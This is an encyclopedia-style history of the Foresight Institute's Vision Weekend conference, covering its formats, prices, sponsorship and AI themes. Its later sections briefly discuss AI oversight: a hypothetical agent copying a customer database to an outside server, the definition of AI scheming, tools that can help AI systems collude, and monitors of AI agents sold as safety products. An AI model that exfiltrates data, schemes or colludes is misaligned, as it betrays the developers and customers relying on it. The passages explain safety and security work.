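# Vision Weekend: the Foresight Institute's frontier technology conference

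## What Vision Weekend is and how it developed, 1994 to 2026

Vision Weekend is a recurring three-day conference run by the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that supports work on nanotechnology, artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, neurotechnology and space. Scientists, company founders, investors, donors and activists attend, usually about 300 in total, according to the institute. The conference is now held more than once a year. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend* lists three editions for 2026, the institute's fortieth year: Old San Juan in Puerto Rico in February, London in June, and San Francisco from 13 to 15 November.

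The organisers announced more than 50 experts for the San Francisco event, which sold out. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2026* lists seven themes: secure AI, AI and neuroscience, longer lives, molecular manufacturing, energy and space, new ways of funding research, and "existential hope", the institute's name for describing very good long-term futures and how to reach them.

Molecular manufacturing, which means building things atom by atom, is now one of seven themes. When the meetings began, it was the reason for holding them, and the attendees were the institute's donors.

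### The institute and its technology

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, a married couple with degrees from MIT, moved from the American Northeast to California and founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986. According to MIT Technology Review, their stated goal was to organise discussion of the technical and social implications of nanotechnology, whose arrival they considered inevitable.

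They used the word more strictly than most people do now. Atoms make sand or computer chips, healthy or diseased tissue, depending on how they are arranged, and Drexler wanted a general way to arrange them. In 1981 he proposed first redesigning proteins, which already work as machines inside living cells, to hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions. Each generation of such machines would help build a better one, until there were "assemblers" able to make almost anything the laws of nature allow. This is molecular nanotechnology, which Drexler presented to a general audience in *Engines of Creation*, published in the spring of 1986, when the institute was also founded.

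The Foresight Institute's *Part I*, the first chapter of a history it wrote around 2017, describes how the design later changed. Swarms of microscopic assemblers proved to be an inefficient way to make things, even in theory. Drexler's warning about swarms of self-copying machines running wild, the "gray goo" problem, also put many scientists off. He replaced the swarm with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, which would turn industrial chemicals into finished products. Critics still doubted that any version could work. The best known, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, debated this with Drexler in 2003.

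### From research conferences to members' meetings

The institute's first big meeting was for scientists. From 27 to 29 October 1989, 150 invited participants from three continents met at a hotel in Palo Alto. The institute had planned to use Stanford, but the Loma Prieta earthquake struck ten days before the opening. Researchers came from MIT, Caltech, IBM, AT&T Bell Labs, DuPont and the University of Tokyo, according to the Foresight Institute's *1989*. MIT Technology Review also puts attendance at about 150.

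A second conference, again by invitation, followed in November 1991. The third, in November 1992, was for a wider audience of entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors, and drew over 200 people. In its February 1993 newsletter, the Foresight Institute announced a plan to hold general meetings in even years and research conferences in odd years.

However, a series of private meetings for members, the Senior Associates Gatherings, grew out of the general conference. A Senior Associate was a donor who pledged at least $250 a year for five years to the institute or to one of two sister organisations. Peterson (1997) gives this definition in *Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering* and adds that the May 1997 meeting was off the record and closed to the press. The Gatherings served the donors' own plans, whether technical, academic, personal or commercial,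 while the research conferences existed to bring scientists from different fields into contact and advance the work.

The date of the first Gathering is uncertain. The Foresight Institute's *Archived webcast of June 25-26 conference* (2011) links to an archive of "Vision Weekends and Senior Associates Gatherings, 1992–2008". But according to the institute's history, the Gatherings began after the general conference of November 1992, so the first item in the archive may be that conference. Nothing definite is known about a meeting in 1993.

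The first Gathering with an eyewitness report took place on 21 October 1994, when over 70 Senior Associates met for a day of talks, with several days of informal discussion before and after. Vetter (1994) described it in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, a long summary on Usenet, the discussion network of the early internet. Steve Vetter was not a neutral observer, since he was a donor and used his own slot to present a new firm for investing in molecular manufacturing, but his account is detailed and shows how the members reasoned.

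Drexler, for instance, explained how a factory could quickly build large objects out of molecules. A robot arm needs about a second to assemble something the size of a bread box from two halves. Smaller arms can make each half from two smaller pieces at least as fast, and so on for about a hundred steps, down to small molecules. If all the arms at each level work in parallel, the whole job takes roughly a hundred seconds. Drexler advised anyone who wanted to rely on the technology to allow twenty years, and anyone who feared that a competitor would get it first to allow ten. Both periods passed without the technology arriving, and in 2026 the institute still described self-reproducing molecular machines as "the frontier".

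The next Gathering was in November 1995, the same month as that year's research conference. Members spent it on practical jobs such as putting the institute's material on the World Wide Web, and two of them used it to found the Feynman Grand Prize for nanotechnology. For the tenth anniversary, they met at a Holiday Inn in Palo Alto from 18 to 20 October 1996. The programme in the Foresight Institute's *1996 Senior Associate Gathering* ends with promises to meet again "next year, same time, place".

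The Gathering stayed in the same place, but the institute moved the next one to 2 to 4 May 1997 after members asked it to stop running the Gathering and the main research conference concurrently in the autumn. Because only a few months had passed since the last meeting, the organisers expected a small, informal "Mini-Gathering" until the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky agreed to speak. The Gatherings then stayed in spring until 2004.

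They also grew, at least in ambition. A meeting on 29 to 31 May 1998 was followed by a weekend on 21 to 23 May 1999, which the Foresight Institute's *"Group Genius" Weekend* advertised for 200 people. That weekend used the DesignShop, a method for planning in groups, instead of lectures. The Gathering of 19 to 21 May 2000 was about the singularity, a predicted point at which technology, especially machine intelligence, changes the world too fast or too deeply to foresee. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity"* describes plans for at least a dozen parallel tracks but gives no attendance figure.

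The evidence for 2001 comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, rather than from the Foresight Institute. Its record of a talk on how things could go horribly wrong, *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), places the Gathering at Stanford University from 20 to 22 April. The Foresight Institute again advertised a meeting of 200 for April 2002. Like the 1999 figure, this is the number it hoped for or had room for, not a count of those who came.

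### A new name and a wider door

The earliest known programme to use the name "Vision Weekend" is the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend*, for the meeting of 2 to 4 May 2003. KurzweilAI (2003), the news site of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, had used the name two weeks earlier when it offered its readers a discount. The institute's later history calls the 1999 meeting a "Senior Associates Vision Weekend", but its announcements for 1999 and 2002 did not use that name, so it was probably applied in hindsight. The programmes for 2003 and May 2004 kept the old name, "Annual Senior Associates Gathering", as a subtitle.

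In 2005 the organisation became the Foresight Nanotech Institute and renamed its Senior Associates "Participating Members", though the older term was back by 2007. It also moved the weekend to San Francisco and back to autumn, holding it on 22 and 23 October, immediately before its annual nanotechnology conference (Foresight Institute, 2005). This was similar to the arrangement members had objected to eight years earlier.

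The Foresight Institute apparently held no edition in 2006, since its advertisement for the weekend of 3 and 4 November 2007 described the October 2005 one as the most recent. For the 2007 meeting, at Yahoo's headquarters in Sunnyvale, the institute broke with custom by opening registration to non-members "as an experiment" and giving the afternoons over to an unconference, in which participants propose and lead the sessions on the day. KurzweilAI's *Foresight Unconference breaks new ground* (2007) confirms that the plan went ahead and praises the result. The site was not a neutral source, however, because Kurzweil had been a headline speaker at the 2002 Gathering.

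Convergence08 followed a year later, on 15 and 16 November 2008, at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View. Its publicity described it as an unconference on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The institute's history lists it as that year's Vision Weekend, and a participant's blog post, *Convergence08* (2008), confirms that it took place.

### The gap and the revival

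The name then disappeared for nine years, though the institute stayed active. It held a conference on molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence in 2010, further technical conferences in 2013 and 2014, and, from September 2014, a series of small workshops that used the planning method from 1999. The event closest to a Gathering was the 25th anniversary reunion at Google's headquarters on 25 and 26 June 2011, which filled a room for 236 people. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight 25th anniversary* (2011) announced that it would include a reunion banquet for Senior Associates.

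The institute evidently did not count the reunion as a Vision Weekend, though it could be considered one under another name. The reunion page has an archive of weekends that stops at 2008 and an archive of nanotechnology conferences that runs to 2013, so someone updated the page at least two years after the reunion without adding a later weekend.

The Foresight Institute revived Vision Weekend in 2017. SF Station's *Vision Weekend*, an entry in a San Francisco events guide, gives the date as Sunday 3 December, with panels on the Saturday at Gray Area, an arts venue. The institute's list of its events since 2010 runs past June 2017 without any Vision Weekend, so the December event was very likely the first since the revival. It is unknown who decided to bring the weekend back, or why then. The institute also started a fellowship for researchers and inventors that year, which suggests a broader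 effort to rebuild its community.

The next edition, "Envisioning a Grand Future", took place in San Francisco on Saturday, 1 December. The Foresight Institute's notice gives no year, but the date and weekday match 2018. The theme on 2 and 3 November 2019 was "Under the Radar", according to the Kurzweil Library's *Vision Weekend* (2019). By then the institute was describing the weekend as its annual member gathering and also inviting like-minded non-members.

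The institute moved its programmes online in 2020 because of the pandemic. No date or place is established for a Vision Weekend in 2020 or 2021, but the weekends may have continued.

### Europe, Puerto Rico and London

The first European edition with a firm date took place from 18 to 20 November 2022 at the Château du Feÿ, a seventeenth-century castle in Villecien, 90 minutes from Paris. The American edition opened two weeks later at the Internet Archive, a digital library in San Francisco, with Sunday sessions in the Berkeley Hills. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekends 2022* (2022) described both as one annual festival "in two countries, over two weekends".

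For its next European editions, the weekend reportedly returned to France in 2023 and went to Bückeburg Palace in Germany in 2024, but exact dates and programmes are lacking for both. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2024* (2024) repeats the phrase about two countries, but this is weak support for a European edition because the phrase had become stock text. The same words appear in the Foresight Institute's *Join Vision Weekend Puerto Rico*, even though Puerto Rico is a territory of the United States.

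The institute's calendar is complete from December 2024 onwards. The Puerto Rico weekends of February 2025 and February 2026 both took place in Old San Juan. The London weekend, from 5 to 7 June 2026, was the first in the United Kingdom. The talks at the San Francisco weekend in December 2025 were recorded, and the recordings are better evidence than a programme. The dates and themes of the November 2026 weekend come from the announcement.

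In the table a dash stands where the place or theme is unknown.

| Date | Place | Title or theme |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 1994 | – | – |
| November 1995 | – | – |
| 18–20 October 1996 | Palo Alto | Tenth anniversary |
| 2–4 May 1997 | Palo Alto | "Mini-Gathering" |
| 29–31 May 1998 | – | – |
| 21–23 May 1999 | Palo Alto | "Group Genius" |
| 19–21 May 2000 | Palo Alto | "Confronting Singularity" |
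| 20–22 April 2001 | Stanford University | – |
| 26–28 April 2002 | Palo Alto | "Exploring the Edges" |
| 2–4 May 2003 | Palo Alto | "Molecular Myth, Manufacturing, Money and Mania" |
| 14–16 May 2004 | Palo Alto | "Putting Feynman's Vision into Action" |
| 22–23 October 2005 | San Francisco | – |
| 3–4 November 2007 | Sunnyvale | "The Unconference" |
| 15–16 November 2008 | Mountain View | "Convergence08" |
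| 2–3 December 2017 | San Francisco | – |
| 1 December 2018 (year inferred) | San Francisco | "Envisioning a Grand Future" |
| 2–3 November 2019 | San Francisco | "Under the Radar" |
| 18–20 November 2022 | Château du Feÿ, France | – |
| 2–4 December 2022 | San Francisco and Berkeley | – |
| 2023 | France (unconfirmed) | – |
| From 1 December 2023 | San Francisco | – |
| 2024 | Bückeburg Palace, Germany (unconfirmed) | – |
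| 6–8 December 2024 | San Francisco and Berkeley | "Paths to Progress" |
| 21–23 February 2025 | Old San Juan, Puerto Rico | – |
| 5–7 December 2025 | San Francisco | Using AI to advance beneficial technologies |
| 6–8 February 2026 | Old San Juan, Puerto Rico | – |
| 5–7 June 2026 | London | Fortieth anniversary |
| 13–15 November 2026 | San Francisco | Fortieth anniversary |

### From one technology to several

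The subject widened over these years, though less abruptly than the change from "nanotechnology" to "frontier technology" suggests. *Engines of Creation* already covered automated engineering design, cheap access to space, the repair of ageing bodies and better ways of publishing arguments. Members brought the same interests to the early Gatherings. The 1994 meeting had a talk on export controls and a track on computer security, and the 1997 programme included life extension and "technolibertarianism".

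In the 1990s, though, most of these subjects were discussed because of their connection to nanotechnology. In 1994, Vetter gave three reasons for discussing computer security: it could help enforce export controls on nanotechnology, it would matter more once nanotechnology made computers vastly more powerful, and it offered a model for keeping nanotechnology safe. As late as 2003, the speakers on privacy and on self-improving software tied their warnings to the arrival of molecular machines.

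By 2007 that link had weakened. Nanotechnology still headed the list of topics at Yahoo, but the list also included synthetic biology, prediction markets, reputation systems, neurotechnology, patent reform and space settlement as topics in their own right, and participants could add more.

The institute has not explained the shift, but its history suggests a likely cause. The United States government's nanotechnology programme had adopted a definition that covered almost any work at very small scales but excluded Drexler's version. The Foresight Institute's *Special Interest Group (SIG) Meetings* describes an evening session at the 2002 Gathering that set out to explain why the public environment outside the institute was "hostile" to discussing nanotechnology's potential impacts. By 2005 the institute had identified the lack of a clear path from existing science to molecular manufacturing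 as a major obstacle. There would have been little new to report at a yearly meeting about a technology that remained decades away, while biotechnology and AI were advancing.

After the revival, the conference presented the other fields in their own right. The 2017 panels covered blockchains, longevity and AI timelines. In 2022 the institute listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, computing and space side by side. For December 2025 it again connected the fields through one technology, this time AI, and asked how AI could advance the rest.

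## How a weekend is run, who gets in and who pays

Talks on these subjects fill only part of a weekend. The institute also gives participants time to run their own sessions, meet organisations looking for partners, show prototypes and compete for a grant. It holds private events around the conference for people with more expensive tickets or existing ties to the institute.

### The parts of the programme

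Each weekend has many short main-stage talks. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico 2026* (2026) announced more than 30 for that February's event in Old San Juan, followed by "meet and greets" with the speakers.

Participants give the lightning talks. In 2019, anyone who had registered could sign up to speak for ten minutes about "the thing everyone is missing", according to the Foresight Institute's *Updated Link Vision Weekend Speakers Program Tickets*.

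During office hours, an organisation keeps a slot open for people to drop in and ask about its work or about joining it. Participants can apply to host a slot after they register. The 21 hosts in Old San Juan included someone from Invest Puerto Rico, two people from a local space foundation and Frances Haugen, a campaigner for transparency in social media. Participants arrange one-to-one meetings themselves, though the institute also matches some people up.

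The organisers keep some control over the unconference. In February 2025 people could choose from more than 20 sessions or apply to host another, according to the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico 2025* (2025). People also have to apply to give demonstrations. The Foresight Institute suggests bringing a new longevity test or a brain–computer interface, or recruiting test subjects for a study.

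The $10,000 grant has changed names but stayed the same size. In February 2025 it was for the top "Path to Progress". For December 2025 the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2025* (2025) called it a project pitch contest, and by November 2026 it was the Idea Grant. Its stated aim is to advance "frontier tech for the benefit of life". The recap of the London weekend, the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend 2026 United Kingdom* (2026), lists the competition but gives no result. The institute's pages for these weekends give no judges or scoring rules, and they don't name any winner, so nobody outside the institute can check what the money achieved.

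### Three days in Old San Juan

The announced plan for All Access Pass holders in Puerto Rico began with a welcome party on Friday 6 February 2026, where they could meet speakers, sponsors, fellows and grantees. The conference was to offer seven tracks, plus office hours, lightning talks and unconference sessions. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico* also advertised private tours of local companies. Saturday was to end with a costume evening at the Antiguo Casino, and Sunday afternoon was for a picnic on the beach. The institute's recordings confirm that talks took place, but not that the rest went as advertised.

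An ordinary ticket covered the conference but not Friday's party or the evening at the casino. It is unclear whether the ticket included the picnic, which the institute advertised to everyone but also listed among the private events.

The two kinds of weekend are easiest to compare in the Foresight Institute's hour-by-hour guide to the 2022 San Francisco event. Sponsors, patrons, speakers and fellows began on Friday evening with drinks by a pool. Everyone attended on Saturday from 9 am to 6 pm. Then the ordinary participants left, while the others stayed for a dinner, a party and the Feynman Prizes, the institute's awards for nanotechnology research. On Sunday the same group had brunch with the speakers at 10 am, and everyone else arrived at 11.30.

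This matters because the institute sells the weekend largely as a way to meet people, but keeps some of the best hours for meeting them private. Others have noticed the gap, and in December 2025 a technology and arts centre in San Francisco advertised Frontier Tower's *Foresight Vision Weekend (Unofficial) After Party*, with open registration, for people who wanted to spend time with conference attendees. The listing showed 59 people going.

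### From lectures to a wall chart and back

The early meetings already left a lot of time for discussion. In Peterson's timetable for May 1997, nearly every speaker had a separate discussion slot. Drexler, for example, had 30 minutes for a progress report, and the audience had 15 to respond. Peterson called the schedule tentative because the organisers changed these meetings as they went along to suit the attendees.

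In May 2000 the institute planned to hold workshops of 10, 25 or 80 people, modelled on the previous year's DesignShop, instead of lectures. Each group's results would feed into the next stage. Participants could add a session on any issue the organisers had missed, and its results would count as much as those of the planned sessions, according to the Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000).

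Lectures returned within four months, at an extra autumn Gathering from 8 to 10 September. The Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000) specifies 45-minute slots, with 20 minutes of lecture, 10 of questions and 15 of informal conversation with the speaker at the front of the room. A second room stayed open throughout for demonstrations and deal-making. Newcomers had an introductory session on Friday, and there was an open microphone on Saturday night.

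The 2007 weekend combined the two approaches. The Foresight Institute's plan, *Foresight Vision Weekend 2007* (2007), set aside Saturday morning for two 45-minute talks and an hour in which participants would draw up the afternoon's schedule with a professional facilitator, Kaliya Hamlin. The wall chart they filled in, which the Foresight Institute (2007) later put online, lists about 60 sessions over two days in eight places, some of them spots in a hallway. The organisers had planned three rounds of sessions for Sunday, but the chart has four, starting at noon. Peterson used one slot to ask whether the institute should promote the benefits of technology or reduce its downsides.

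Anyone could write on that chart, but in 2025 people who wanted to host a session had to apply. Applications help organisers avoid duplicates and weak sessions, though they also give organisers the final say over subjects that matter to participants but not to them.

The institute kept experimenting with formats after the revival. At the weekend of 1 and 2 December 2018, small groups were to write 30-year scenarios for one technology each, then look for conflicts between them. In 2019, a panel of three fellow speakers responded to each talk before the audience asked questions. Their task was to argue why the idea was or was not worth pursuing. This format tested ideas harder than any of the others, and the institute's outlines for 2026 include nothing like it. Meet and greets are friendlier, but a speaker may hear no serious objections there.

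### Off the record, then on video

Keeping the Gathering off the record lets founders admit more about a struggling firm. According to the 1997 timetable, Jim Von Ehr gave an update on Zyvex, a nanotechnology start-up, another founder followed, and the members then discussed both companies. The same rule means that outsiders know the scheduled speakers and topics but rarely what was said.

The institute now publishes recordings of talks, including several from London in June 2026. People who could not afford a ticket can watch them, and anyone can check what the speakers said. But speakers who are being recorded have good reason to leave out unfinished results and company secrets.

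The institute lists recordings of stage talks but not of office hours, unconference sessions or dinners. It also separated public from private discussion in September 2000, when it advised people with confidential legal problems to wait until after the public questions and then approach Tom Hartman, who was starting a nanotechnology division at a large law firm. Partnerships and job offers are most likely to begin in unrecorded conversations, which makes them hard for anyone studying the conference today to trace.

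### Is it by invitation?

For most of its history the weekend was a members' meeting rather than an invitation-only one. Anyone willing to make the pledge could apply to become a Senior Associate.

In 2007 the Foresight Institute experimented with offering its 200 places to non-members as well as members. In 2018 attendees generally had to be members again, according to the institute's *Limited Income Support for Vision Weekend Dec 1-2 Available*, which offered to waive the $250 membership fee on a small number of tickets for people who could not afford it. By 2026 the institute sold tickets without requiring membership.

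*Vision Weekend United Kingdom* (2026), the Foresight Institute's listing on the events site Luma, did make registration "subject to host approval". But on its Luma calendar the institute labelled the listing as a description only and sent buyers to its own event page for tickets. That page listed tickets without that condition. The approval step may therefore have controlled only a list of names on Luma.

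"Invitation-based" is accurate for the main speakers and for people who come through the institute's own programmes. Herzog (2025), who works on epigenetics and ageing, attended the Puerto Rico weekend of February 2025 as part of a Foresight Fellowship and presented research there. The phrase is misleading for the paying audience, because anyone who buys an All Access Pass before they run out can attend even the private events. Among paying attendees, only those who ask for a cheap ticket face selection.

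### What a ticket costs

In 1997 the fee was $95, which covered the reception, two lunches and handouts. Newcomers also paid the first $250 of the Senior Associate pledge, bringing their total to at least $345. The Foresight Institute's *Advancing Beneficial Nanotechnology* (2005) lists the 2005 price as $195 for members who booked by 1 July, $295 by 1 September and $395 after that. KurzweilAI reported that the price fell to $99 in 2007 because Yahoo provided the venue.

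Prices were higher after the revival. The events guide GarysGuide (2023) listed the San Francisco weekend of December 2023 at $700. A year later the Foresight Institute charged $500 for the conference alone and $1,900 for All Access, and said both prices would double after 15 November. The All Access Pass cost $2,000 in December 2025 and £1,900 in London in June 2026. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a site that lists jobs and events, listed London's ordinary ticket at £500, but its summary was written by AI.

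The price of an ordinary ticket has risen much more than US consumer prices, which have roughly doubled since 1997, though buyers no longer need to make a five-year pledge. The institute still treats much of the price as a donation. It tells American buyers that the benefits are worth 20% of the ticket price and that the rest is tax-deductible as far as the law allows. On that basis, the $2,000 pass in the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend US 2025* (2025) consists of $400 in benefits and a $1,600 donation.

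Junior researchers and builders who could not afford the 2026 London weekend could apply for a £100 ticket until 10 April. The Foresight Institute's *2026 Vision Weekend UK Apply for Subsidized Attendance* (2026) credits sponsors for the discount and offers free entry to a few volunteers. The £100 ticket did not cover travel or the private events. For the 2025 weekend in Puerto Rico, the institute offered a subsidised day pass and gave preference to Puerto Rican applicants.

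### What sponsors buy

Sponsors were involved in these meetings long before the revival. MG Taylor, the company behind the DesignShop, helped pay for the 1999 weekend. Technanogy, an incubator for nanotechnology firms, was the corporate sponsor of the September 2000 Gathering. It staffed a table at the reception and invited members to bring technical proposals.

The institute now publishes a price list. Each level cost $5,000 more in November 2026 than in December 2023:

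| Level | San Francisco, 2023 | San Francisco, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | $5,000: one ticket, logo, introduction on stage | $10,000: one ticket, logo, private events |
| Silver | $10,000: two tickets, logo, possible place in a fireside chat | $15,000: as Bronze, plus a "tailored presentation spot" |
| Gold | $15,000: three tickets; as Silver, plus introductions to relevant participants | $20,000: two tickets; as Silver, plus arranged one-to-one meetings |
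| Platinum | $20,000: four tickets; all of the above, plus the opportunity to give a keynote | $25,000: three tickets; as Gold, plus help in creating one track |

Selling speaking time is therefore not new, but the top sponsorship level has changed. A keynote is one speech, and the audience can discount it if they know who paid. A sponsor who helps create a track may influence which questions it covers and who answers them, and listeners cannot easily tell what or who was left out.

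A price list doesn't show what anyone bought, and the institute's list of themes for San Francisco in 2026 names no sponsors. For London, however, the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend United Kingdom 2026* (2026) lists seven themes, five of them labelled "Powered by" with a sponsor's name. Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, backed the AI theme, and its employee Marius Hobbhahn gave a talk called "The Case for AGI Safety Products". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) ARIA and SPRIND, the British and German agencies for ambitious research, also backed themes and had staff on the list of speakers and partners. Existential hope and nanotechnology (the institute's original subject) had no named sponsor.

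The overlap does not prove that sponsors bought their places on stage. A session on new ways to fund research would be odd without ARIA, whoever sponsored it. "Powered by" may not always mean that an organisation gave money. X, the research laboratory that calls itself "The Moonshot Factory", had its name on a track at the Puerto Rico weekend in February 2026 but was not listed as a sponsor. The sponsors' names were also public, and their money helped pay for the cheap tickets.

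The institute publishes no rules alongside its price list on who has the final say over a sponsored track, whether a sponsor can veto a speaker, or whether a critic of the sponsor gets a place. Its San Francisco speaker list also doesn't distinguish people the institute invited from people whose organisations paid for a "presentation spot". Marking the paid talks would cost nothing and would let the audience take the payment into account.

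## What is discussed and who speaks

In San Francisco in December 2025, the whole first day was devoted to "AI for X", with talks on using AI in biology, neuroscience, space research and physics, and on improving AI itself. The second day, "Funding X", was about who pays for ambitious research. In London in June 2026, AI was one of seven themes, alongside neurotechnology, longevity, nanotechnology, existential hope, funding and "Now What?", which was about putting ideas into practice. The themes for San Francisco in November 2026 were much the same, except that energy and space replaced "Now What?".

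The announcements are a poor guide to who spoke and on what topic. The Foresight Institute advertised a talk on universal AI assistants by Greg Wayne of Google DeepMind for December 2025, but its later list of presenters omits him, and his recorded talk on the subject is from London six months later. The later list also omits Ed Boyden, Richard Ngo and Anders Sandberg, although the institute recorded all three in December. The institute announced that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research would speak in London on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, but he spoke about safety products. The institute's event page for November 2026 is an announcement with no recordings, so its list shows only whom the organisers expected.

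The talks are short. Nine December recordings run from just under 10 minutes to just over 17. They are listed alongside *Grand Futures & The Post-Human Coral Reef*, an episode of the Foresight Institute's podcast.

### Two approaches to AI

The December session on improving AI was to include Adam Goldstein on "a new paradigm for AI" and Andrew Trask on AI that preserves privacy. The next two large weekends each covered one of these subjects.

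London's theme, "Emerging AI Paradigms", was mostly about what might follow today's systems. Rish's *Beyond Scaling* covered continual learning, in which AI keeps learning after its initial training. Patarroyo's *Open-Endedness* was about systems that keep producing new things without a fixed end point. AI Safety Tracker, an events site, called this a dedicated AI safety track in *Vision Weekend UK 2026*. That fits Hobbhahn's talk, but the other two titles suggest research into making AI more capable.

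The November theme, "Secure & Sovereign AI", is about protecting AI systems and distributing control of them. It followed a related "Cypherpunk" track in Puerto Rico that February, backed by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Cypherpunks want to use cryptography to protect people from governments and companies.

### What "secure" and "sovereign" mean

The institute used the same name for a workshop of about 80 people in Berlin on 18 and 19 July 2026. The Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* describes three areas of work. The first is using AI to find weaknesses in software, attack systems to test them, and write mathematical proofs that code behaves as intended. The second is privacy, for example computing on encrypted data. The third is getting many AI systems with different owners to cooperate safely.

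The Foresight Institute applies the term "sovereign AI" to individuals and communities, who would own the computers their AI runs on. The term usually refers to countries. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, links it to governments' wish to manage their dependence on foreign technology.

The Foresight Institute's *I. Local Compute*, a call for grant applications, explains why the institute wants to fund a cluster of machines that an average person could run at home, perhaps selling its idle time to cover the cost. Five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to the institute, and researchers who rent from such companies may expose their data, face steep price rises or lose access altogether. According to a companion call, *II. Coordination and accountability*, the US Department of Commerce put export controls on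 two AI models in the summer of 2026, and researchers lost access to models overnight.

This differs from most work on alignment, which tries to give a model the goals its developers intend. Suppose a company's AI agent might copy a customer database to an outside server. Alignment researchers would try to train the agent so that it does not attempt this. Security engineers would assume that it might, and deny it access to the database or have a second system block the transfer. The engineers' method can work even if nobody knows the agent's goals, but it fails if the agent finds a gap in the defences.

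The institute has funded the second approach. The Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) offered $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year for security, neurotechnology, safe interaction between many AIs, and automated research and forecasting. The institute excluded general alignment research, noting that many other funders already focused on aligning AI systems.

By 2026 the distinction was less sharp. The institute was asking for work on "decentralized alignment", in which AI agents monitor and check one another so that no single company, laboratory or government has to be trusted to do it. It wanted to test an idea from the researcher Andrew Critch, in which agents would agree on boundaries to respect, such as those around a person or a community, instead of combining everyone's preferences into one goal. Each party would then have something to fall back on if cooperation failed.

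One difficulty with spreading AI so widely is that a company cannot withdraw a dangerous model from strangers' home computers as it can from its own servers. The institute accepts that open computing "can be dangerous in some ways" and that tools for cooperation can also help AI systems collude, but it responds that centralisation has risks too. That is true, but it does not establish which risk is greater for the most capable models.

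One of the Berlin talks, by Pascal Berrang, was about zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The owner of a private model might use one to prove that the model has a certain safety property without handing it over for inspection. But the method only works for properties that someone can define exactly, and "will not deceive its user" is hard to define that way.

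### Can AI safety be a business?

Marius Hobbhahn's London talk, *The Case for AGI Safety Products*, has the same title as an essay he published. The essay gives the argument in full, though he may have put things differently on stage.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn defines such products as ones that make AGI meaningfully safer and also earn a profit. His best example is software that monitors AI agents at work. Other products would test models for dangerous behaviour, attack them to find weaknesses, or help developers understand what happens inside them. He defines AGI more narrowly than most people do, as an AI that can automate safety research, for instance by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months.

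Companies will pay to solve the problems they have now, so selling to them helps with AGI only if the solutions carry over. Hobbhahn expects they will because he thinks AGI will be a scaled-up version of current systems, so many of today's tools should still work on it. He also thinks some everyday problems have the same solutions as extreme ones. Access controls that stop a dishonest employee can also stop a misaligned model, and engineers who have built a reliable monitor for one kind of failure can adapt it to another.

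Spending on IT security is about 5 to 10% of the IT market, and spending on AI safety could grow in a similar way if AI takes over a growing share of the economy. Safety work will also need this money. Hobbhahn expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that investors would provide such sums faster than donors.

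Hobbhahn argues that ordinary companies would come too late to do the job, even if there is money to be made. A firm interested only in profit waits until customers have suffered a failure and ask for protection, but the worst AI risks have to be prevented from happening even once.

He doesn't claim that this works for all safety research. He thinks theory and most governance work have no obvious product and belong in nonprofits. He also considers the first step decisive, because if today's solutions do not carry over, building products is a distraction. He concedes that even the case for monitoring "has not yet been verified in practice".

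One reader of the longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, who was considering building monitors, suspected that they would mainly make AI reliable enough for companies to use more of it. Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors could make AI applications more capable, but thought they were unlikely to speed up development of the most advanced models because AI companies already have hundreds of employees working on that full time. The reader replied that better applications would still make developing those models more profitable, a point Hobbhahn's answer does not address.

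Another danger is that the company changes course. Hobbhahn gives the example of a firm that sells safety tests to AI developers, finds they will pay more for tests of a model's abilities, and gradually moves into that business. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit*, a forum essay that supports commercial safety work, gives OpenAI as the usual warning. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 it had removed "safely" from its mission statement, and about half its safety researchers left that year. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI sells AI models and Hobbhahn wants to sell tools for controlling them, but a safety company whose largest customers are AI developers would still have a reason not to upset them.

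Hobbhahn has an interest in the outcome. Apollo Research had begun building monitors for AI coding agents and was turning itself into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. He raises this kind of problem himself and says he personally worries about motivated reasoning.

### If society no longer needs people to decide

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish philosopher, spoke in San Francisco in December 2025 on "AI & Leviathan". The title recalls Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which describes the state as an artificial person made up of its subjects. The abstract for a seminar Sandberg gave the institute on the same subject outlines his reasoning.

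In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, Sandberg starts from the fact that people have limited minds and find it hard to coordinate, so they rely on laws, markets and even queues to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. A queue, for example, saves people from having to negotiate who goes first. If such institutions extend human thinking, Sandberg argues, software can too. AI would change how hard it is to reach agreements, how large organisations can usefully grow, and who does the mental work. Eventually, society might be able to produce material welfare without people acting on their own judgement, which would make human autonomy optional. Sandberg asks whether people can enjoy the benefits of much better coordination and still have a liveable place in the world.

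The conclusion is about production, but people have other reasons to value making their own decisions. A society could protect autonomy by law even if doing so made everyone somewhat poorer. But workers and taxpayers have always had some power because governments needed them, and laws may be harder to defend once that need is gone.

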